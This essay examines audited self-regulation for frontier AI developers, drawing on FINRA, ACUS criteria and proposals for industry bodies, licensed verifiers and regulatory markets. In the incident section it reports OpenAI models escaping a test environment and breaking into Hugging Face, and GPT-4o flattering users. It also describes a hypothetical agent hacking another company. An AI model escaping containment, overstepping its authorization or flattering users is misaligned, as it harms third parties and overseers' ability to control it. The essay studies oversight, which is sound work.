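# Audited self-regulation for frontier AI: what the term covers and how to specify it

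## What does "audited self-regulation" mean?

Under audited self-regulation, a private body applies rules to the companies in an industry, and somebody else checks how well it does so. The term comes from United States administrative law, where it has had a fairly precise meaning since the 1990s. The best-known example there is the regulation of stockbrokers. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people use the term more loosely, for almost any scheme in which AI companies set their own safety rules and outsiders review the results.

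Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each law on the subject sets its own threshold for who counts, based for instance on the computing power used in training or the developer's revenue. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a document stating which severe risks the developer tracks, at what thresholds it will act, and how. The usual risks are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems acting outside human control. Because developers write their own frameworks, they can also change them. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself alone while its competitors raced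 on.

Discussions of outside checking often conflate evaluation, audit and certification. An evaluation tests a model or a safeguard to establish a fact about it, such as how often the model correctly answers questions about growing a dangerous virus. In an audit, an outsider examines evidence against a stated standard and gives an opinion. The auditor may use evaluation results, but may also need internal records and interviews with staff to learn what the company did after receiving the results. A certification is a formal statement that a company meets a standard, and it may bring a legal or commercial benefit, such as some protection in lawsuits.

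Audits also differ in scope. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer did what its framework or the law requires. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework, if fully followed, would keep risk acceptably low. A developer can pass a compliance audit even if its framework is too weak to do this.

### The 1994 definition and its conditions

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises Congress and agencies on procedure, defined the older term in Recommendation 94-1, *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique* (1994). Under this definition, Congress or an agency delegates the power to implement and enforce laws or agency regulations to a private self-regulatory organisation (SRO), while the agency keeps powers of independent action and review. The SRO is often an association of the regulated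 firms.

That definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily call self-regulation. Hammond (2016), in *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, uses essentially the same definition and excludes voluntary and purely private schemes. She also excludes the American television ratings system, which the federal communications regulator approved but does not enforce, and the many private bodies that write technical standards but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them.

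ACUS recommended audited self-regulation only where it could be both effective and fair, and set conditions for each. For effectiveness, the standards must be clear and capable of objective application, even if applying them takes some judgment. A private body must have the expertise and authority to do the work and, alone or together with other such bodies, jurisdiction over every regulated firm. It must also have a motive, which ACUS said might come from interests its members share, monitoring by the groups that non-compliance would harm, the prospect of legal liability, or the prospect that government will regulate directly if the private body fails.

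The supervising agency has to meet a similar test. Even after delegating, it needs expertise in the subject, knowledge of how the SRO and its members run their internal controls, and enough resources to audit them. ACUS also wanted legislation to expressly authorize the delegation and set out its limits. The agency should be able to enforce the SRO's rules itself, compel the SRO to enforce them, review every rule and every enforcement action, and amend or repeal rules it finds inadequate. It should also examine how the rules affect competition.

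For fairness, ACUS asked that decision-makers be informed and unbiased, that the SRO make rules and decide cases much as an agency would, and that parties have a right of appeal. The public should have the same access to the SRO's regulatory records that freedom-of-information law would give it to an agency's.

These requirements address the dangers that ACUS saw in audited self-regulation: uneven enforcement, capture of the regulators by the industry, and rules that keep new competitors out. ACUS thought good procedure could reduce these dangers, but only if organised groups outside the industry can take complaints to the agency. It considered self-regulation undesirable where the potential for institutional self-interest is too great.

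### Michael's survey

The recommendation drew on a survey that Douglas Michael, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, carried out for ACUS in the early 1990s. It covered federal programmes in fields as varied as stock exchanges, commodities trading, farm marketing agreements, medical laboratory certification and the review of medical care under government insurance. Hammond, writing two decades later, knew of no other cross-industry study of SROs.

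The effective programmes typically had an industry whose members were organised, expert and motivated to comply, work that consisted of applying clear rules objectively to individual cases, and an agency that knew enough to audit the result. ACUS reported that programmes that agencies had terminated or never put into effect lacked at least one of these elements.

The pattern in these programmes gives reason to worry about a scheme that lacks one of the elements, but it does not establish that a scheme with all of them will work. Nobody set the programmes up as experiments, and it is easier to judge that an industry was "motivated" or an agency "expert" once one knows how the programme turned out. Hammond adds that Michael did not examine the programmes by the ordinary norms of administrative law (public participation, deliberation and transparency), so a programme could count as a success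 in his survey and still be hard for outsiders to follow or challenge.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers and on their own account. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the member-regulation arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA under a 1934 statute.

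Membership is compulsory. A company that wants to sell shares to the public can choose among stock exchanges, each with its own rules, but Thomas points out that a brokerage firm can register only with FINRA. FINRA has about 3,200 member firms with 630,000 registered individuals, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). An expelled firm has no rival body to join, so expulsion puts it out of the business.

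A new rule passes through FINRA's departments and committees to its board, which may put it out for public comment. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which also invites comments. Within 45 days of publishing the proposal, the SEC must approve it, disapprove it or open proceedings on whether to disapprove it. The SEC can extend this deadline, but if it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. Minor changes take effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Once approved, a FINRA rule has the force of law. The SEC can also add to or delete from FINRA's rules on its own initiative, but rarely does.

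This is close supervision on paper, but Hammond argues that it is deferential in practice, citing a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the SEC issued only one disapproval between 2009 and 2011. The figure is a little ambiguous, because the two bodies usually negotiate before any formal decision when the SEC has doubts about a rule. A supervisor that gets its changes through negotiation will also issue few disapprovals. But outsiders see little of that negotiation, which is part of Hammond's complaint.

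FINRA carried out 970 risk-based examinations of member firms in 2025 and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. That year it barred 187 individuals and suspended 235, and it suspended four firms and expelled one. It also imposed $74.2 million in fines, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

A hearing panel decides contested cases first. Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and FINRA's board may review the council's decision. A firm or broker that still objects can appeal to the SEC, which considers the matter afresh and can change or cancel the penalty, and then to a federal court of appeals. Firms and brokers therefore have the right of appeal that ACUS asked for, though going through every stage can take years.

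The industry pays for its own regulation. Regulatory fees made up about 60 per cent of FINRA's $1.66 billion operating revenue in 2025, and most of the rest came from charges for services and contracts with other regulators. FINRA must file any new fee with the SEC. A regulator that depended on fines for income would have a reason to impose them, so FINRA budgets as if it will collect none and allows its board to spend fine money only on a short list of purposes, such as investor education and better examination tools.

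Control of FINRA's board is unsettled. FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024) describes a board with a majority of public governors, who may have no material business relationship with a broker-dealer. In November 2026, however, Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to approve an industry majority, which would undo a safeguard that followed a 1996 SEC enforcement action against NASD. The SEC's power to approve or reject the request is the kind of retained power that ACUS had in mind. Congress has greater power over FINRA. According to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*, a House bill would transfer FINRA's rulemaking, examination and enforcement to the SEC, although it has made little progress.

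The SEC also checks the quality of the inspections. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (1986) reports that the SEC found hundreds of violations that SROs had missed when it evaluated their examinations of brokers. That finding is forty years old, and a raw count is hard to interpret without knowing how many violations the SROs did catch. But it does show that "audited" referred to oversight by a public agency with its own inspectors, who could discover what the private inspectors had missed.

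### How the meaning shifted

In the 1994 sense, the government audits the self-regulator, but in discussions of AI the term often means that a private firm audits the company, and a public body does not have to oversee either one.

American regulators have also used private auditors, but within public programmes. The legal scholar McAllister distinguishes third-party verification from public endorsement of self-regulation, and federal agencies established all eight verification programmes in McAllister's study. In *Cooperative Implementation of Federal Regulations*, a follow-up to his survey, Michael looked at firms that police themselves with no SRO between them and the agency. He concluded that this could work, provided that the firms reported on their own compliance and had an economic incentive to take part, and that the agency monitored them closely and kept up some inspection and direct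 enforcement of its own.

The AI proposals that now go by similar names fall into roughly three arrangements. One is a supervised SRO modeled on FINRA. In Thomas's version, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every AI company above a certain size to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association to which most leading developers already belong. The Forum would write binding rules, subject to the agency's approval, and collect fees from its members. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. If the developer skipped them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. The agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. Thomas concedes that such a body would have perhaps a dozen members, each of them powerful, while FINRA has thousands. He would counter this with independent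 directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene.

The arrangement is much simpler when a company hires an auditor. The developer writes its own framework, hires an outside firm to examine whether it followed that framework, and agrees with the firm on what the examination will cover. Neither holds delegated public power. If the auditor's opinion is unfavourable, the consequences depend on the contract, publicity, or whatever law applies. This arrangement may still be worth having, since an outsider with good access can discover things the public would otherwise never learn. But FINRA's record is poor evidence for how well it would work, because it lacks most of what gives FINRA its force (compulsory membership, rules with legal effect, the power to expel, and an agency that oversees it).

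Competing licensed verifiers fall between these. A public body licenses several private organisations to assess developers, and each developer picks one. Thomas describes a California bill, SB 813, under which a government commission would set standards and license "independent verification organisations", and companies that passed their assessment would gain some protection from liability. Participation would be voluntary, whereas under a related proposal, "regulatory markets", a developer could not deploy a model without a licensed auditor's approval. In both designs the government supervises the verifiers, much as the SEC supervises FINRA, but a developer that finds one verifier too strict can switch to another, which an American stockbroker cannot do.

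## Which separate jobs does the label cover?

A supervised SRO, a hired auditor and a set of licensed verifiers differ mainly in who does what. The work splits into about ten jobs, and a word like "audit" can refer to one or most of them. Bogen (2025) warned in *Assessing AI* that such words risk losing their meaning unless people say what each exercise is for.

| Job | What it involves | Who could do it |
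|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Deciding what a developer must do and how much risk is acceptable | The developer, an industry body, an agency, a legislature |
| Producing facts by testing | Running evaluations of models and safeguards | The developer's staff, specialist firms, government institutes |
| Analysing evidence | Weighing tests, records and interviews against the standard and giving an opinion | An auditor or an embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside the company) |
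| Certifying or permitting release | Turning the opinion into a formal status or a decision | The developer's board, a licensed verifier, an agency |
| Monitoring after release | Watching for misuse and for changes to the product | The developer, an auditor with continuing access |
| Investigating incidents | Finding out what went wrong and why | The developer, outside researchers, an agency |
| Imposing sanctions | Fining, suspending or expelling a developer that breaks the rules | An SRO, an agency, a court |
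| Allocating liability | Deciding who pays for harm | A legislature, the courts |
| Informing the public | Publishing results and their limits | The developer, the auditor, an agency |
| Overseeing the auditors | Licensing, inspecting and disciplining them | An agency, or a private body under one |

### One model, from standard to incident

Tarn, an invented developer, is preparing to release a model called Tarn 3. Its safety framework rules out releasing any model that would give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. An industry body or a legislature could have written this rule instead, and might have said how much help is "substantial". If nobody defines that, two careful auditors could disagree on whether Tarn passed, even with the same evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside audits of AI developers, points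 out that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. They mostly require a developer to have some policy of its own.

The next job is testing. Tarn's staff measure how well the model answers laboratory questions, and an outside biosecurity firm tries to get dangerous help from the finished product with its filters switched on. Suppose the model does well on the questions and the firm gets past the filters in one attempt out of twenty. Without tests like these, an auditor would have to rely on Tarn's documents, and would learn what Tarn intended but not what the model can do.

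Someone has to work out what level of risk these two results imply, or readers will interpret the scores however they like. That means judging whether the questions measure skills that novices actually lack, whether one in twenty is too many for a product with millions of users, and whether the firm attacked the version Tarn will sell. The typical mistake, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, is to apply to the whole company a finding that is true only of what the auditor examined. For example, Tarn may have tested its main product carefully while a customised version for one client runs with weaker filters. Or thieves may be able to copy the model from a poorly protected server and run it with no filters.

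If the auditor concludes that the filters are not good enough, Tarn's board could hold the model back, and so could a licensed verifier or an agency if the law requires its approval. If only Tarn's management can hold the model back, the auditor's opinion is advice, and management will weigh it against the downsides of a late release.

Suppose Tarn fixes the filters, gets a certificate and releases the model. A month later it lets the model search the web and loosens a filter that annoyed customers. Without monitoring, Tarn will go on advertising a certificate for a version it no longer sells. Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates lapse after a material change. They would have auditors review slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, respond to events such as new releases, and use automated monitoring for settings that change from day to day. They admit that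 there is no consensus yet on which changes are material.

Then an agent running on Tarn 3, which carries out long tasks by itself, breaks into another company's computers. Tarn can fix the security flaw quickly, but finding out why the model tried this will take longer, and Tarn may not want to look very hard. If nobody investigates, the same cause may produce a different incident later. Something similar really happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the models' behaviour, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't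 look independent at all* (2026), they initially had only two days, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than their own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation.

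Sanctions and liability are easy to confuse because both can cost Tarn money. A sanction punishes Tarn for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. If nobody can impose one, breaking the rule may be cheaper for Tarn than following it. Liability determines who pays for the damage at the other company. If the law leaves this unclear, Tarn may point to its certificate and the auditor to the limits of its contract, and the victim may recover nothing. Brundage and colleagues warn lawmakers not to create such a gap when protecting auditors from lawsuits. They still favour some protection, because a small audit firm that risked having to pay for a disaster might refuse the most dangerous clients.

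Some of this has to be public so that customers can tell a developer that passed from one that failed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair, while the board and in some cases a regulator receive the full report. Somebody also has to check the auditor, because outsiders otherwise can't know whether Tarn's auditor was careful or rushed. A second auditor with the same access could repeat the work and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

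### Good tests without the power to stop

A developer can do one of these jobs well and leave another undone. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release: automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. Some experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, and the other results looked good, so OpenAI went ahead. Monitoring revealed the problem within days, and OpenAI restored the earlier version.

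This was partly a failure of testing, since OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. But the people who had noticed something also could not stop the release. OpenAI later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

Staff warnings also had little effect before the Hugging Face incident. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. A release permit would not have prevented this incident, because the public never had access to the versions involved, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's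 escaping models show why* points out. The power to stop a model would need to cover testing and internal use as well as release.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and another developer with the same test results could have released its model.

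The US government's testing programme leaves out a different job, which is showing the public whether the testing is any good. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework for these reviews is confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

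### Producing facts and weighing them

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research drew several distinctions between kinds of outside risk assessment. The distinction he thinks comes up most is between fact generation and evidence analysis. Fact generation includes attacking a model's filters or trying to break into a developer's servers, while evidence analysis includes judging whether the developer's argument that a model is safe holds up.

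Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do both jobs, since they plausibly require very different skills. He also suspects that in the most dangerous period outsiders will produce only a small share of the relevant facts, and developers will report the rest. An analyst would then be several steps removed from any particular test, and would gain little from working alongside the people who ran it. On this view, the hackers who test Tarn's servers need not belong to the firm that judges Tarn as a whole.

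He finds it odd that Brundage and colleagues define an audit as both verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices. They want auditors to choose their own methods and measures instead of approving the developer's. Abstraction errors are a good reason for this, since an analyst who receives only results cannot easily tell whether the developer tested the right system. But Brundage and colleagues do not require everyone to work for one organisation, so a lead auditor could hire specialists for particular tests if it coordinated them and took responsibility for the whole audit.

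The two positions therefore differ less than they seem to. Working for a separate organisation puts an analyst at little disadvantage if they can order tests that the developer would not have chosen and confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Without those powers, the analyst has to rely on what the developer reports, which is a serious weakness if Shlegeris is right about where most of the facts will come from.

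Shlegeris also asks how much of the evidence readers get to see. An assessor may examine a developer's private information and publish only the conclusion. He calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as criticism and expects to change the name. His test is whether the conclusion relies on facts that the report leaves out. Readers have to trust an assessor who reports that a model scored 40 per cent, but they have the fact, which they lack if the assessor reports only that things look fine on the basis of private information. Sometimes the withheld information is the assessor's own, such as test questions it wants to keep out of a developer's training data.

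OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is an example of such secrecy. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may explain how either kind of omission limits its conclusions, which gives readers a rough idea of how much is missing. This explanation helps less when Apollo never saw the evidence. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can withhold information for security or commercial reasons and will choose which staff the assessors may speak to.

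An assessor must also choose between assessing a developer's current risks and assessing its preparedness for later ones. Shlegeris expects risks to remain minor until shortly before they become severe. If so, a run of reassuring reports would give little warning. An assessment of preparedness could warn earlier, but it depends on contentious assumptions about how AI will develop.

His remaining distinction is how easily developers can be compared. Rankings put pressure on the companies at the bottom, but they also discourage companies from sharing information that might put them there. According to Shlegeris, METR deliberately made its Frontier Risk Report very hard to use for comparisons. AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard, made comparison easy, but that required a way to score undisclosed information. It at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some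 people at Google DeepMind said that this made the scorecard less credible. Yet if an assessor fills such gaps with a best guess, any developer that is doing worse than people think is better off saying nothing. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment from the point of view of the Forum's members, the developers. It lists three purposes:

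- Confirmation: an outsider checks the developer's own work by re-running tests, reviewing their design, or tracing the argument from the results to the claim that the model is safe.
- Robustness: an outsider tests the model with different methods, which may include attacks on its safeguards.
- Supplementation: an outsider provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance by designing a biology test for internal use.

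Confirmation mostly involves analyzing evidence, although re-running a test also produces facts. Robustness and supplementation mostly produce facts. The Forum acknowledges that each method has limits. A reviewer of test designs will not catch mistakes in how staff ran the tests. A reviewer of safety arguments sees how the developer intended a safeguard to work, which may not be how it performs under attack. Testing safeguards by attacking them depends heavily on the attackers' skill, and even experts can miss weaknesses.

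The Forum explicitly excludes assessments of regulatory compliance, and none of its three purposes involves deciding on a release or imposing a sanction. Bogen's list of goals is wider: informing people about a system's risks, evaluating whether safeguards are adequate, communicating the results to those concerned, and changing what companies do. A developer could get all the help the Forum describes without publishing anything or changing what it does. Bogen concludes that no single group of assessors or type of assessment can achieve everything people want from assessments.

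### Jobs that conflict

Some of these jobs conflict when one organisation does both. If Tarn hired a firm to design its biology tests, and a year later hired the same firm to confirm that the tests are sound, the firm would be judging its own work. The same would be true if it advised Tarn on its filters and then certified them. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting, as in financial auditing. This need not stop an auditor from telling a client what is wrong, because the conflict arises when the auditor designed what it is judging. They note that security testers often help a company fix the weaknesses they find, and remain adversarial in how they look for them.

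It is less clear how to handle auditors who also write the rules. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early account of Apollo Research's plans, describes auditors testing models, drawing up standards with developers, and advising policymakers. Apollo argued that auditors see inside many companies and have no direct profit motive to advance AI as fast as possible. Both points are fair, but auditors gain from rules that require more audits, particularly the kind they sell. Apollo acknowledged that auditors have some perverse incentives. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that assess AI developers, including Apollo, METR and Transluce. They may well know more about auditing AI companies than anyone else, which is a reason to consult them but not to let them make the final decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself recommends that government give final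 approval to the standards for auditors.

An investigator who certified a model before an incident has a reason to conclude that the certification was sound. An assessor who relies on a developer's goodwill for access will find it hard to publish damaging findings, let alone punish anyone. Shlegeris finds this tension concerning, though he says Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with developers.

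One body can do several of these jobs, as FINRA does, but FINRA works under the SEC's supervision. Apollo Research likewise thought that auditors' recommendations would be guaranteed to improve safety only if they were backed by regulatory authority.

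## Why give these jobs to private bodies rather than a government agency?

Governments usually regulate dangerous industries through an agency with its own inspectors, and they could regulate AI developers the same way. Advocates of private bodies argue that an agency would do some of the jobs badly. Few of them want government to stay out altogether, but they disagree about which jobs an agency should keep.

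### The case against a single agency

The first argument for private bodies is that developers know things that agencies don't. Thomas points out that a regulator would need to understand how a company trained a model and what its safety tests found, and that much of this is a trade secret or know-how that only insiders have. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Ball (2025) thinks that companies would share more with a neutral private body because they fear that a government regulator would use the information against them. He may be right, but a private body that could punish companies would presumably make them wary too.

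Rules for AI also go out of date quickly, and some are too vague to apply. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023, updated for a law journal in 2026), Hadfield and Clark compare AI rules with Canada's toy regulations. A soft toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds. Nobody has written such an exact test for whether an AI system is "robust" or "fair", and Hadfield and Clark doubt that legislatures and agencies can write such tests fast enough.

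China has shown that a state can set numerical standards for AI models. Its national standards committee requires developers of generative AI to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and at most 5 per cent of the second. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how this affects the quality and cost of the models, and that Chinese regulators can intervene in companies more directly than Western ones can.

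Another common argument, which Thomas makes, is that agencies cannot match the salaries AI companies pay. Ball also opposes a central agency, but he concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes have by most accounts hired well. He worries more about budgets. The federal bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has had support from both parties, yet by his account it has too little money and outdated computer systems. Underfunding is a real risk, although an agency could charge developers fees, as a private body would.

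Ball also expects a general AI regulator to attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens. Lawyers or doctors, for instance, might press the regulator to require that a licensed human review whatever an AI system produces. He thinks elected legislatures should settle such conflicts publicly.

Finally, rival developers need a way to bind one another, though this is an argument for binding rules more than for private ones. A company that tests for longer releases its models later and may lose customers and investors, so each company may want everyone to be more careful without wanting to go first. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree privately to longer testing. An agency can make rules compulsory for everyone as well as an industry body can.

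These arguments do not justify letting companies write the rules themselves. How much risk or bias to accept is a political question, and Hadfield and Clark object to leaving it to technical committees staffed mostly by the companies concerned. The resulting standards can also be hard for the public to access. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

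### Regulatory markets

Hadfield is an academic, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Their proposal, regulatory markets, would have government decide what regulation must achieve and let private firms compete to achieve it. An early version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), distinguishes the idea from self-regulation on the ground that government, and not the regulated company, sets the outcomes. The system would work as follows:

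1. Government sets an outcome, either as a number (such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. It requires every developer to buy oversight from one of them. Developers may choose their regulator and switch.
4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises breaches, perhaps using AI tools of its own.
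5. Government keeps checking the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, since all of them must achieve the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will draw investors and engineers into building better oversight tools, which they think government is badly placed to invent.

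The proposal's main example for frontier AI is the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed firm that attacks models to find their weaknesses. A public expert group would license these firms under the general principle that their work must justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks cannot get a model to help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. The group would decide what counts as "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art", re-examine the firms often at first, and add more specific requirements as it learned more.

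In the self-driving car example, government can compare regulators by counting their clients' crashes. It cannot wait for biological attacks to happen and count those, so the expert group would have to judge the regulators by the quality of their tests. The "outcome" is then a matter of expert opinion, and the original idea loses much of its simplicity.

The small number of frontier developers also weakens the case for private regulators. Hadfield and Clark argue that government would find it easier to oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators than, say, 1,000 companies. But Thomas puts the number of frontier developers at about a dozen, so government would save little effort there. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and must face a real risk of losing them. A dozen developers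 would support such a market better than three, but a regulator with only two large clients could lose much of its income by offending either.

Private bodies can fail at these jobs when government neglects its part. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely safe from lawsuits over their mistakes. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, government inspectors had repeatedly warned that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate. A regulatory market would still need public money and technical experts within government, though perhaps less of both than direct regulation.

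### Ball's opt-in scheme

Ball borrows the idea of competing private regulators but makes joining voluntary for developers. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies that are technically credible and independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, certify the developers that meet them, and audit each one annually. The commission would periodically audit the bodies and decide whether to renew their licences.

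In return, a certified developer would get protection from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation for harm) when customers misuse its models. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not apply if a model escaped from the developer's own computers and did damage, because no customer would be involved.

Competition between private bodies could lead developers to choose the most lenient one. Ball's answer is collective punishment. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lax body, and B's model causes a major harm that proper oversight would have prevented. The commission can revoke the body's licence, and both companies then lose their protection. A therefore has a reason to avoid lax bodies even if its own models are safe.

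Thomas sees a flaw in this. Ball also wants specialised bodies for niches such as open-source models, and some of these might have very few members. If a body has only one client, that company has no peers to worry about. Thomas would require a minimum number of members, which would make each body more like a self-regulatory organisation.

A voluntary scheme also depends on how much developers value the protection from lawsuits it offers. Ball considers this a strength because companies that prefer ordinary liability can stay out, so the scheme has to compete with existing law. But Thomas argues that developers already discount the worst disasters, because the damages would exceed anything they could pay. Protection from lawsuits over those disasters is worth little to a company that would be bankrupt anyway. Developers would therefore join mostly for protection against claims over smaller,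 more frequent harms, while the case for governing frontier AI rests largely on catastrophic ones.

### Thomas's supervised SRO

Thomas would make membership of the Frontier Model Forum compulsory for developers above certain thresholds (based for instance on computing power, revenue and research spending), so they could not opt out or choose a different self-regulatory body. The agency supervising the Forum could draw on experts from the government's existing centre for AI standards, but Thomas wants the agency to be separate so that the centre can continue its own work.

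Each member company would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. Safety researchers on loan from the companies would help technical committees write the rules for audits. The rules would include tests for particular dangers and might also set a minimum testing period before release or a minimum share of revenue to be spent on safety.

Rulemaking would follow FINRA's pattern. The agency would fully review major rules, but smaller changes, such as an updated test, would take effect immediately. The law would require the agency to finish its reviews within months, which Thomas hopes would let the rules keep up with the technology. He gives the agency the final decision on rules and penalties partly because American courts enforce constitutional limits on how far Congress can hand public power to private parties.

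The danger is that the biggest companies would write rules to suit themselves. Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep newcomers out. But a rule can also favour one way of doing business, regardless of what compliance costs. Ball notes that developers who publish their models for anyone to download often cannot monitor how people use them. If the Forum required such monitoring, it might exclude these developers. The rule might be justified, but companies that sell access to closed models should not decide whether to adopt it.

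Thomas relies on the agency and the public to catch rules like this. He argues that because the Forum would have so few members, outsiders could follow it more closely than they can follow FINRA. This is plausible, but he does not specify how many directors should be independent, and on a board with so few companies that number could determine the outcome of most votes.

### When would a market of auditors work?

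*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market in which AI companies must use private auditors. The model has 50 auditors, 50 companies, and a government that pays the auditors but cannot tell good ones from bad ones in advance.

Each auditor chooses whether to be thorough or cheap. A thorough auditor has some chance of catching an unsafe company, but earns less because good tools and staff are expensive. In the main version of the model, a cheap auditor catches nobody. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before they act, so they can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a thorough auditor. Unsafe companies develop faster and usually win the race to market, but risk a disaster that would lose them the prize. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it down. Over time, auditors and companies tend to copy their most successful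 peers.

In Bova et al.'s numerical example, a company that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast. If the prize for winning is large, the model implies that society would prefer caution whenever the chance of disaster exceeds about 33 per cent, but unregulated companies would settle on caution only above about 78 per cent. Bova et al. call the range between these figures the "dilemma zone", and set the risk in their example at 60 per cent.

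They compare two ways for government to pay auditors. With a bounty, an auditor gets money for each unsafe company it catches. The alternative, which they call a "vigilant" incentive, is to pay every auditor and take the money back if government discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. In the example, thoroughness costs an auditor 1 unit of profit, the payment is 1.2 units, and a thorough auditor has a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company. Their formulas then give these average profits:

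| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, cheap auditor | Vigilant, thorough auditor | Vigilant, cheap auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, an auditor that invests little does better than a thorough one in every row. A thorough auditor deters companies from unsafe behavior, so it catches nobody and earns no bounties. Auditors learn to stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

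In the bottom row, where companies adjust to the auditor they have, the vigilant payment makes thorough auditing more profitable than cheap auditing. This happens when *g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²), where *g* is the payment, *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the profits of cheap and thorough auditors before the payment, and *p*ₗ is the cheap auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. If that chance is zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of thoroughness. Here the payment of 1.2 exceeds the threshold of 1, so the condition holds.

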